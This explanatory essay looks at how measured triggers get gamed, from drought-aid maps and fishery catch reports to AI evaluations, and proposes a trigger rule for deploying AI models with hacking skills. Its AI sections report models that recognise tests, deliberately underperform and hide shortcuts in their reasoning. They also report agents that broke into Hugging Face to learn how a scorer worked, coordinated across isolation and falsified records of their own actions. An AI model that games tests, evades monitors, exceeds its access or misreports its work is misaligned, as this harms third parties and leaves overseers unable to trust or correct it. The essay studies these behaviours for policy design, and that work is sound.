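The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays ranchers for lost grazing when their county is dry enough on the Drought Monitor, a weekly map that experts take turns drawing. Congress tied the payments to the map in the 2008 farm bill. The map triggered $7 billion in payments between 2011 and late 2018, according to MPR News' *There's a lot at stake in the weekly U.S. drought map* (2018). The government has since used the same payment records to distribute about $1 billion more for 2023 and 2024, according to the Farm Service Agency's *Emergency Livestock Relief Program*, so a rancher can be paid twice because of a single drought classification.

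Until recently, a county had to spend eight consecutive weeks in severe drought before ranchers there qualified for the smallest payment. On July 8, 2026, the department cut this to four weeks and backdated the change to January 1 (Zajkowski, 2026, *Safety Net Programs Expand for Drought*). The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers* gives the current scale.

| County's drought class during the grazing period | Monthly payments |
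|---|---|
| Severe (D2) for four consecutive weeks | 1 |
| Severe for at least seven of eight weeks | 2 |
| Extreme (D3) at any time | 3 |
| Extreme for at least four weeks | 4 |
| Exceptional (D4) at any time | 4 |
| Exceptional for at least four weeks | 5 |

Extreme drought (D3) has no minimum duration for triggering payments. A single week of it in part of a county brings eligible ranchers three payments, while four weeks of severe drought (D2) bring one. A map author who moves a line a few miles for one week can triple what every eligible rancher in the county receives.

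Wilburn Harris, who keeps about 70 cattle in Missouri, received nearly $11,000 in federal drought relief in 2023 and said he would otherwise have had to sell many of them. The next year his county spent one week in severe drought before it rained, and he got nothing, according to IPM Newsroom's *Federal drought relief policies leave some farmers out to dry*. His pasture had been in poor condition for about a month before the drought map showed it.

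Each drought map carries its author's name and contact details. David Simeral, a map author, told a reporter that the work was "physically and emotionally draining", and he often has to justify his decisions to politicians who monitor drought aid and ranchers who did or didn't get it (HPPR's *How Do You Map A Drought?* (2018)). Iowa's state climatologist hears every week from farmers who think the map is wrong. Dartmouth's *U.S. Drought-Monitoring System Outpaced by Climate Changes* lists advocacy by local politicians among the factors experts consider.

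The Drought Monitor's map authors have several protections against lobbying. They don't set the payment rules, and they hand the map to a colleague after about two weeks, so nobody can lobby the same person all summer. Around 500 people follow the drafts on an email list and can object to an odd change. When a rancher calls, the author checks whether rainfall, soil moisture and other data support the complaint, and follows the same procedure however many people call, according to USDA's *Five Facts About the United States Drought Monitor*. Reports from the public are never the only grounds for changing a class (U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification*). Nobody revises a map after publication (U.S. Drought Monitor's *What is the USDM?*), so later lobbying can't secure a payment that the published map didn't trigger.

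None of these accounts describes an author who gave in to pressure, but complaints could bias the map even if every author is honest. *USDA Livestock Forage Disaster Program and Ranching in the Southwest U.S* (2025), by the Southwest climate research group CLIMAS, found that ranchers typically complain when they aren't being paid. Suppose the map puts ten counties in too dry a class and ten in too wet a class. If complaints lead authors to correct five of the too-wet errors and none of the others, ten of the fifteen remaining errors favor ranchers. Outsiders can't easily check for this bias, because the program's administrators don't store payment data systematically and CLIMAS could not get reliable figures. A field specialist in Missouri has noticed another bias, which is that the map responds faster in counties where farmers send in photographs.

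Politicians have also tried to change what the map measures. Oregon's senators urged the use of more indicators, including mountain snowpack and cutoffs of irrigation water, because their constituents' aid depended on the result (Senator Wyden's office's *Wyden, Merkley Seek Updated Science Measurements for Oregon Farmers and Ranchers*). A 2025 bill would have lowered the payment trigger and set up a working group to improve the map's data, according to Northern Ag Network's *Legislation Reintroduced to Improve Livestock Disaster Assistance & Drought Monitor*. The senators may be right about the data, though a bill that also lowers the trigger invites suspicion. CLIMAS also concluded that the map misses the timescales that matter for grass in Arizona and New Mexico and may understate ranchers' losses. It is useful to ask whether supporters of such a proposal would still want it if it reduced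 payments.

Ranchers don't always want the drought map to show drier conditions. Senator Thune's office (2021) complained that ranchers could cut emergency hay on some conservation land at D2 but lost that right at D3. A rule that grants a benefit at one level and removes it at the next creates pressure both to raise and to lower the rating. The two pressures may cancel out, but this is a poor way to design a benefit.

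### Fish that nobody reported

Ranchers can only argue with the people who draw the drought map, but fishing crews supply much of the data. Agnew and colleagues (2009) estimated that illegal and unreported fishing took 11 to 26 million tonnes a year worldwide. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that crews threw back about 9 million tonnes a year in the early 2010s, roughly a tenth of what they caught. Much of that discarding was legal, and quotas can cause it. A crew that has used up its cod quota but still has haddock to catch will throw cod back, usually dead.

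Unreported catches distort the stock estimate. In the earlier example, 50 million cod were alive at age six and boats had reported catching 20 million from the same group the previous year, so about 83 million must have been alive at age five. That implies a fishing mortality rate of 0.31. If the boats had really caught 30 million, 94 million would have been alive at age five and the rate would have been 0.43. Scientists who trusted the reports would think the rate was close to a target of 0.3 when it was more than 40% above it.

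Steady under-reporting does little damage. If crews have always reported two-thirds of their catch, scientists underestimate the stock by about a third and recommend a quota a third too small. The crews then exceed it by half, which brings the real catch back to roughly the right amount. Under-reporting does more damage when crews start to hide a larger share of their catch. A harvest control rule gives them a reason to do that just as the stock falls below the trigger level, when accurate data matter most.

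In 2012, Scottish courts fined a group of skippers who had landed about £63 million of undeclared mackerel and herring between 2002 and 2005. Processing factories had helped them by using hidden scales. Simmonds and colleagues (2010) compared the mackerel catch records with surveys of eggs and tagged fish, and estimated that boats had removed 1.7 to 3.6 times as many mackerel as they reported. From 2005, the UK made fish buyers register and file their own sales records, which inspectors could compare with the skippers' records.

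A similar comparison, of market sales with reported catches, exposed the southern bluefin tuna fraud that led managers to shelve their first tested rule. Investigators found that Japanese markets had sold far more tuna than boats had reported catching, by one estimate 178,000 tonnes more over two decades. Japan disputed the size of the excess but accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes, half its previous quota.

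Monitoring changes both what crews report and how they fish. After New Zealand put cameras on more than 100 inshore boats, crews reported 46% more discarded fish, about 3.5 times as many encounters with albatrosses and nearly seven times as many captured dolphins. Actual dolphin captures almost certainly did not rise that much. Crews know when a human observer is aboard, and analysts found that New England groundfish boats fished differently on observed trips. Observers on one trip in five therefore mostly record how crews fish when watched, a problem that cameras on every trip avoid.

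### Developers who choose the test

AI companies want high scores on tests that impress customers and low scores on tests that trigger restrictions. The best-documented gaming involves the first kind. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned to appeal to voters, on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second, while the version Meta released to the public placed about 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of 10 points, the highest scorer will look about 20 points better than it is.

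A company could use the same trick in reverse on a hacking test by reporting the lowest of many scores. There is no public evidence that any company has done so. A more likely problem is that testers stop trying once the result is acceptable. On one set of high-school-level hacking tasks, the best published result was 72% until late 2024, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reached 95% with simple changes to prompts and tools, though newer models also helped. Whether a model crossed an entry level of 90% would have depended on who ran the test. Anthropic admitted this kind of weakness in its sabotage tests, writing in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

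OpenAI made a stronger effort before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, much as an attacker might, and tested that version. Training and testing such a version is expensive, and a company has little commercial reason to do it unless a rule requires it.

Companies have changed definitions shortly before they would have applied. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would have met the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its framework. It also released GPT-4.1 that month without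 a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of skipping the safeguards against misbehavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it had no definitive test for that ability. A company that writes the rule, measures the risk and interprets the result can reach a convenient answer without lying.

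### Models that recognize a test

An AI model can also affect the measurement of its own risk if it can tell when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort a thousand records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. On the scale that Jolly and colleagues used for fire indices, where random guessing scores 0.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, about 13% of the transcripts included output from the model suggesting that it might be in a test. In February 2026 the evaluation company Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the results would have been of little use.

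Recognizing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be 1%, so a restriction that takes effect at 2% will not be triggered.

Some models have also underperformed on purpose. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers to chemistry questions after reading that a high score would keep it from being released. Training reduced o3's covert misbehavior of various kinds from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but it also made the model recognize tests more often, so part of the improvement may be limited to tests. *Why do models task game?* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's likelihood of gaming a task depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. The weapons risk assessment in Google's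 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now includes a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance.

Many of these findings depend on reading the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task, and training can easily make that text an unreliable indicator. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analyzed a small training run for its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

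Signs of shortcuts in the solutions also became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same amount, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An official who counted only mentions would have seen a large improvement and might have relaxed a restriction. In a comparable run without the pressure on visible reasoning, mentions stayed about constant, so that pressure probably caused the drop. The run with the pressure was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

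A developer can also put this kind of pressure on a model by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the training reward for its Mythos model, and that the same error affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Nobody knows how much this changed what those models write.

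### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

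The agents already had a way to get the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found each one by the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included a check on the method, so the answers alone would have earned a pass.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and a score that counts only successes doesn't reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though no one at the company was trying to cheat. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. A rule that relies on such records needs a copy that the agents can't alter.

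### Defenses and their gaps

Keeping the test questions private stops developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. The secrecy can fail because an evaluator has to send the questions to a model that usually runs on the developer's computers. A developer may also have some of the questions from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became widely known only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test. Epoch AI kept back a smaller set of problems to check for memorization. A private test still can't show whether the model recognized it as a test or whether the testers prompted the model badly.

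Outside evaluators who work inside the company can notice both. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days, and they read transcripts that no outsider would otherwise have seen. But OpenAI decided which events they could investigate, and earlier incidents in training were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although METR reported no important unexplained redactions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it needs good relations with companies and had considered whether a harsh report would discourage others from inviting investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that OpenAI should have given the kind of access and independence that US transport crash investigators have. METR would like later investigations to trace misbehavior to particular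 training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Several indicators are harder to game when different people control them. The tuna boats could falsify their logbooks but not the fish markets' records. Five capability tests run by one company offer much less protection, because a model that recognizes tests, or a team that prompts it poorly, will lower all five scores together. Attack counts and breach reports don't depend on how the model behaves in a test, but they come too late to justify a release.

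Random audits are better at catching repeated cheating than a single false entry. In British Columbia, hook-and-line boats fishing for groundfish carry cameras on every trip, and auditors compare about a tenth of the footage with the skipper's logbook. If the two don't match, they review the whole trip at the skipper's expense. If auditors check two of a trip's 20 hauls at random, they have a 76% chance of catching a skipper who falsified ten hauls, but only a 10% chance of catching one who falsified a single haul. An AI company that wanted to hide a dangerous result might need to falsify only one test. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter only cheating worth less than $100,000. It would be better to check every one of the few tests that decide a release.

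The strongest evidence that measurements should be made by someone independent of those who gain from the results comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, and many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

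An auditor with no stake in the result can still make honest mistakes, and an AI evaluator paid from a central fund still needs computing power, model access and technical help that only the developer can provide. The people who draw the drought map have no stake in the payments, but they still spend part of the week answering calls from people whose payments depend on it.

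## A worked example of a rule for AI deployment

Suppose a government wants a rule for AI models that are good at hacking. The illustrative rule below combines features of fire, drought, fishery and AI rules. Its numbers and the readings in the trial year are invented to show how the parts interact.

Cyberattacks suit a trigger rule better than most AI dangers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, predicts that AI will break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so fairly minor harms should appear before major ones. Organizations also already report many attacks, and these reports can be counted.

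### Two indicators and four levels

Each month, outside testers give the model 50 new hacking tasks and try to get around its safeguards. The model-level indicator is the share of tasks the model completes. The developer can lower this score by improving the safeguards.

The ambient indicator is an attack index based on the number of serious break-ins that organizations report each month, with 100 set as the monthly average for a fixed base year. The index shows how active attackers are but doesn't isolate AI's share, which investigators often can't determine. The agency counts each attack once, however many victims it has, so that one breached supplier doesn't look like 2,000 attacks. It must also record the number of victims, or a very large attack would barely move the index. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents with a shared cause for the same reason, so that many small harms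 show up as one large one.

The score sets the level of restriction, and an attack index of 200 or more makes it one step stricter. The extra step doesn't apply to a model at full release, because restricting a model that gives attackers little help would prevent very little. Caputo and colleagues also recommend reassessing released models when the threat changes, with governments supplying information that companies lack.

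| Level | Score to enter | Score to leave | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | – | – | Anyone |
| Identity checks | 20% | 10% | Anyone who proves who they are |
| Vetted users only | 40% | 30% | Approved security workers; everyone else gets an older, weaker model |
| No outside access | 60% | 40% | The developer's safety staff and government testers |

The gap between entering and leaving is widest at the top because Caputo and colleagues advise larger safety margins where the danger is greater.

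The two middle levels resemble what companies already do. In April 2026, OpenAI began to rely less on limiting what its models would do for security work and more on checking who was asking (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In November, it initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

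The remaining parts each follow a precedent.

| Part | Setting | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Start at vetted users until readings justify a looser level | Anthropic's ASL-3, which applied before tests had shown a need for it |
| Tightening on the score | Two readings in a row at the entry level, or one at least 10 points above it | Idaho's three-day mean, which keeps one odd reading from deciding |
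| Tightening on the attack index | One reading of 200 | Britain's two-month delay in recognizing the 2026 rise, which leaves no time for a second reading |
| Relaxing | Three readings in a row at or below the exit level (150 for the attack index), one step at a time | The Rocky Mountain flow chart for lifting campfire bans |
| Sudden fall in the score | If 10 points below the average of the last three, it counts only after other testers confirm it | Tuna market records, which exposed false catch reports |
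| Who measures | Evaluators whom an agency assigns at random and pays from a common fund; attack victims report within 72 hours | Gujarat's pollution auditors |
| Who decides | The agency announces the level, which changes even if the agency does nothing | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts |
| Notice | 48 hours before tightening, a week before relaxing | Idaho's 96 hours, but shorter because attackers can use the time too |
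| Override | Only for an invalid reading; written reasons, a 30-day limit, and a second body's consent to renew | The tuna commission's exceptional circumstances |
| Changes to the rule | None while the level is vetted users or stricter | Anthropic's and OpenAI's rewrites when readings were close to a threshold |

The short notice is a problem because vetting takes longer than 48 hours. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of access for security work. The company aims to answer applications for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, within two days. The target for the middle tier, which allows authorized break-in tests, is two weeks, but high demand made reviews slower in the autumn of 2026. The highest tier has no target response time because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

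The developer should vet defenders in advance, while anyone with identification can still use the model. If defenders applied only once the level tightened, many would lose access just as attacks were rising. Hugging Face had a similar problem during the break-in of July 2026, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond and it turned to an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Advance vetting would be a large job, since Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organizations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

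### An invented year

At the start of the year, the model is available to anyone who passes an identity check. Its true score is 30% all year. A wave of AI-assisted attacks runs from March through August, with a lull from May to July. For simplicity, we assume that restricting this model doesn't change the number of attacks, since the attackers also use other models.

Testers run their tasks in the first days of each month, and the attack index covers the previous month. The last column shows a simpler rule with the same four levels. It uses the same threshold for entering and leaving each level, and it acts on every reading without checking it.

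| Month | Score | Attack index | What happens | Level in force | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 105 | | Identity checks | Identity checks |
| February | 42% | 110 | Noisy reading | Identity checks | Vetted users |
| March | 28% | 105 | Attacks begin to rise | Identity checks | Identity checks |
| April | 32% | 220 | The rise becomes visible | Vetted users | Vetted users |
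| May | 30% | 260 | Developer requests an override | Vetted users | Vetted users |
| June | 28% | 190 | Lull | Vetted users | Identity checks |
| July | 56% | 180 | False alarm from leaked answers | No outside access | Vetted users |
| August | 30% | 170 | Agency cancels July's score | Vetted users | Identity checks |
| September | 32% | 230 | August's attacks become visible | Vetted users | Vetted users |
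| October | 8% | 130 | Suspicious fall | Vetted users | Full release |
| November | 28% | 120 | | Vetted users | Identity checks |
| December | 30% | 110 | Third calm reading | Identity checks | Identity checks |

February's score is bad luck. With 50 tasks, a model whose true score is 30% will reach 40% or more about one month in 12. A rule that tightened after every such score would impose a needless restriction about once a year. Waiting for a second reading, unless the first is very high, reduces needless restrictions to about one in nine years.

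In May the developer asks the agency to lift the restriction because a foreign company has published the weights of a similar model and customers are leaving. The agency refuses, because a rival's release doesn't invalidate a reading. If the rival model makes the restriction less useful, the agency can consider that when it next revises the entry levels.

The July score is wrong because the answers to many of the tasks had leaked onto the internet and the model looked them up. OpenAI had a similar worry in 2026, when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In the invented year, evaluators take most of July to find the leak. Until then, the false score and the raised attack index together close the model to everyone outside, including hospital security teams during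 an attack wave.

That is the rule's worst mistake, and the design caused it as much as the leak did. Vetted defenders need the model most when attacks are frequent, so a better rule would let the attack index restrict access to vetted users but no further. Closing the model completely would then require a score of 60%.

October's score of 8% is very unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true score of 30% would score that low less than once in 5,000 tries. Nobody had changed the safeguards, so the agency sends in other testers, who get 30% with different methods. The first team may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. That is enough reason to distrust a sudden improvement that nobody can explain,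 though it doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted. Under the simpler rule, the agency would accept the 8% and drop even the identity checks.

Over the year the full rule changes the level four times and the simpler one nine times.

### Changing the exit level and the delay

The table shows how the same year turns out with different settings for the attack index. "Restricted" means vetted users only or stricter.

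| Version | Months restricted | Restricted months outside the attack wave | Months of the wave without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written (exit at 150, one-month delay) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Exit just below 200 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Exit at 100 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Three-month delay | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Exit just below 200 and three-month delay | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Simpler rule | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With an exit just below 200, the restriction lifts in August after three quiet readings during the lull, just as attacks pick up again. Users and attackers both gain a month of access. This is worthwhile only if restricting the model for a month does more harm than leaving it available for a month of the wave. With an exit at 100, the restriction never ends, because ordinary months in this year have readings of 105 or 110.

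A longer delay does more damage than either change to the exit level. When the index arrives three months late, the restriction begins in June, halfway through the wave, and lasts until the following February. It covers almost as many months of the year as before, but more of them are months when it isn't needed. The rule gives victims 72 hours to report in order to keep the delay short. Anthropic's June framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Under that deadline, the count for March would not be complete until the middle of April.

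The simpler rule imposes restrictions in only five months, but it leaves half of the wave unrestricted. It would have left a fourth month unrestricted if leaked answers had not happened to raise July's score.

One year can't show which settings are best. The lull in this example favors a low exit level, but a wave that ended for good in May would favor a higher one. To choose the settings, an agency would have to run the rule through thousands of simulated years with random errors, as fisheries scientists do, and let the restriction affect the number of attacks.

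### What a monthly rule can't handle

Even when the rule works as written, it leaves March unrestricted, because nobody can count attacks before they happen. A country can absorb a month of additional data breaches, but not a month of an engineered epidemic. A trigger rule therefore suits cases where the harm starts small and the government can still impose restrictions after it begins. In other cases, the government needs to decide on restrictions before the activity starts.

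Publishing a model's weights fails the second condition, because they can't be recalled if a later reading shows more risk. The government should require approval before publication, based on tests of the model after testers have removed its safeguards, as an attacker would. Caputo and colleagues conclude that extremely capable models may pose an unacceptable risk whatever safeguards they have, if attackers can remove those safeguards. For such models, the approval rule would amount to a permanent ban on publication. When the evidence is closely balanced, the government should refuse, because it can reverse a refusal if defenses improve.

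Harm can also come too quickly for a monthly reading. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Gomez and colleagues suggest that some events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model, should trigger a response before anyone has confirmed harm. Their proposal is modeled on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox. Under this example rule, loss of control would immediately move the model to no outside access. A theft should instead trigger a warning to likely targets, because closing access doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen copy. Neither measure prevents the first incident. Because a first incident involving biological weapons could be catastrophic, the government should address that risk by requiring approval before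 a model's release.

Internal use is a bad fit for the same reasons, and also because the levels don't restrict it. Even at "no outside access", the developer's own agents could be running the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used one model already on the market and another that OpenAI had not released. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its systems, and that Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions.

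A better rule would require a model to pass a behavior test before staff or agents use it, and would keep isolation and monitoring permanently. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. One of its tests gives a model very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A company could set a pass mark for such a test, though a model that recognized it was being tested would also pass.

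Foreign models are the hardest case, because neither a trigger nor an approval rule binds a developer outside the country's reach. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. A domestic restriction can give defenders more time, but it can't keep the ability from attackers indefinitely. Once an unrestricted foreign model is as useful to attackers as the restricted one, most of the remaining protection has to come from better defenses and international agreements.

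Prior approval has drawbacks, especially when nobody has written down the conditions. The preview of GPT-5.6 that the US government requested in June 2026 reached only around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the public launch followed 13 days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the government and the companies as negotiating access case by case. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. This is a good argument against unwritten conditions, but a weaker one against an approval rule with published tests and a deadline for the decision.

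Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Somebody would still have to create the tests and train people to judge the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. If an approval rule didn't specify those three things, officials would have to negotiate each release, as they did with GPT-5.6.
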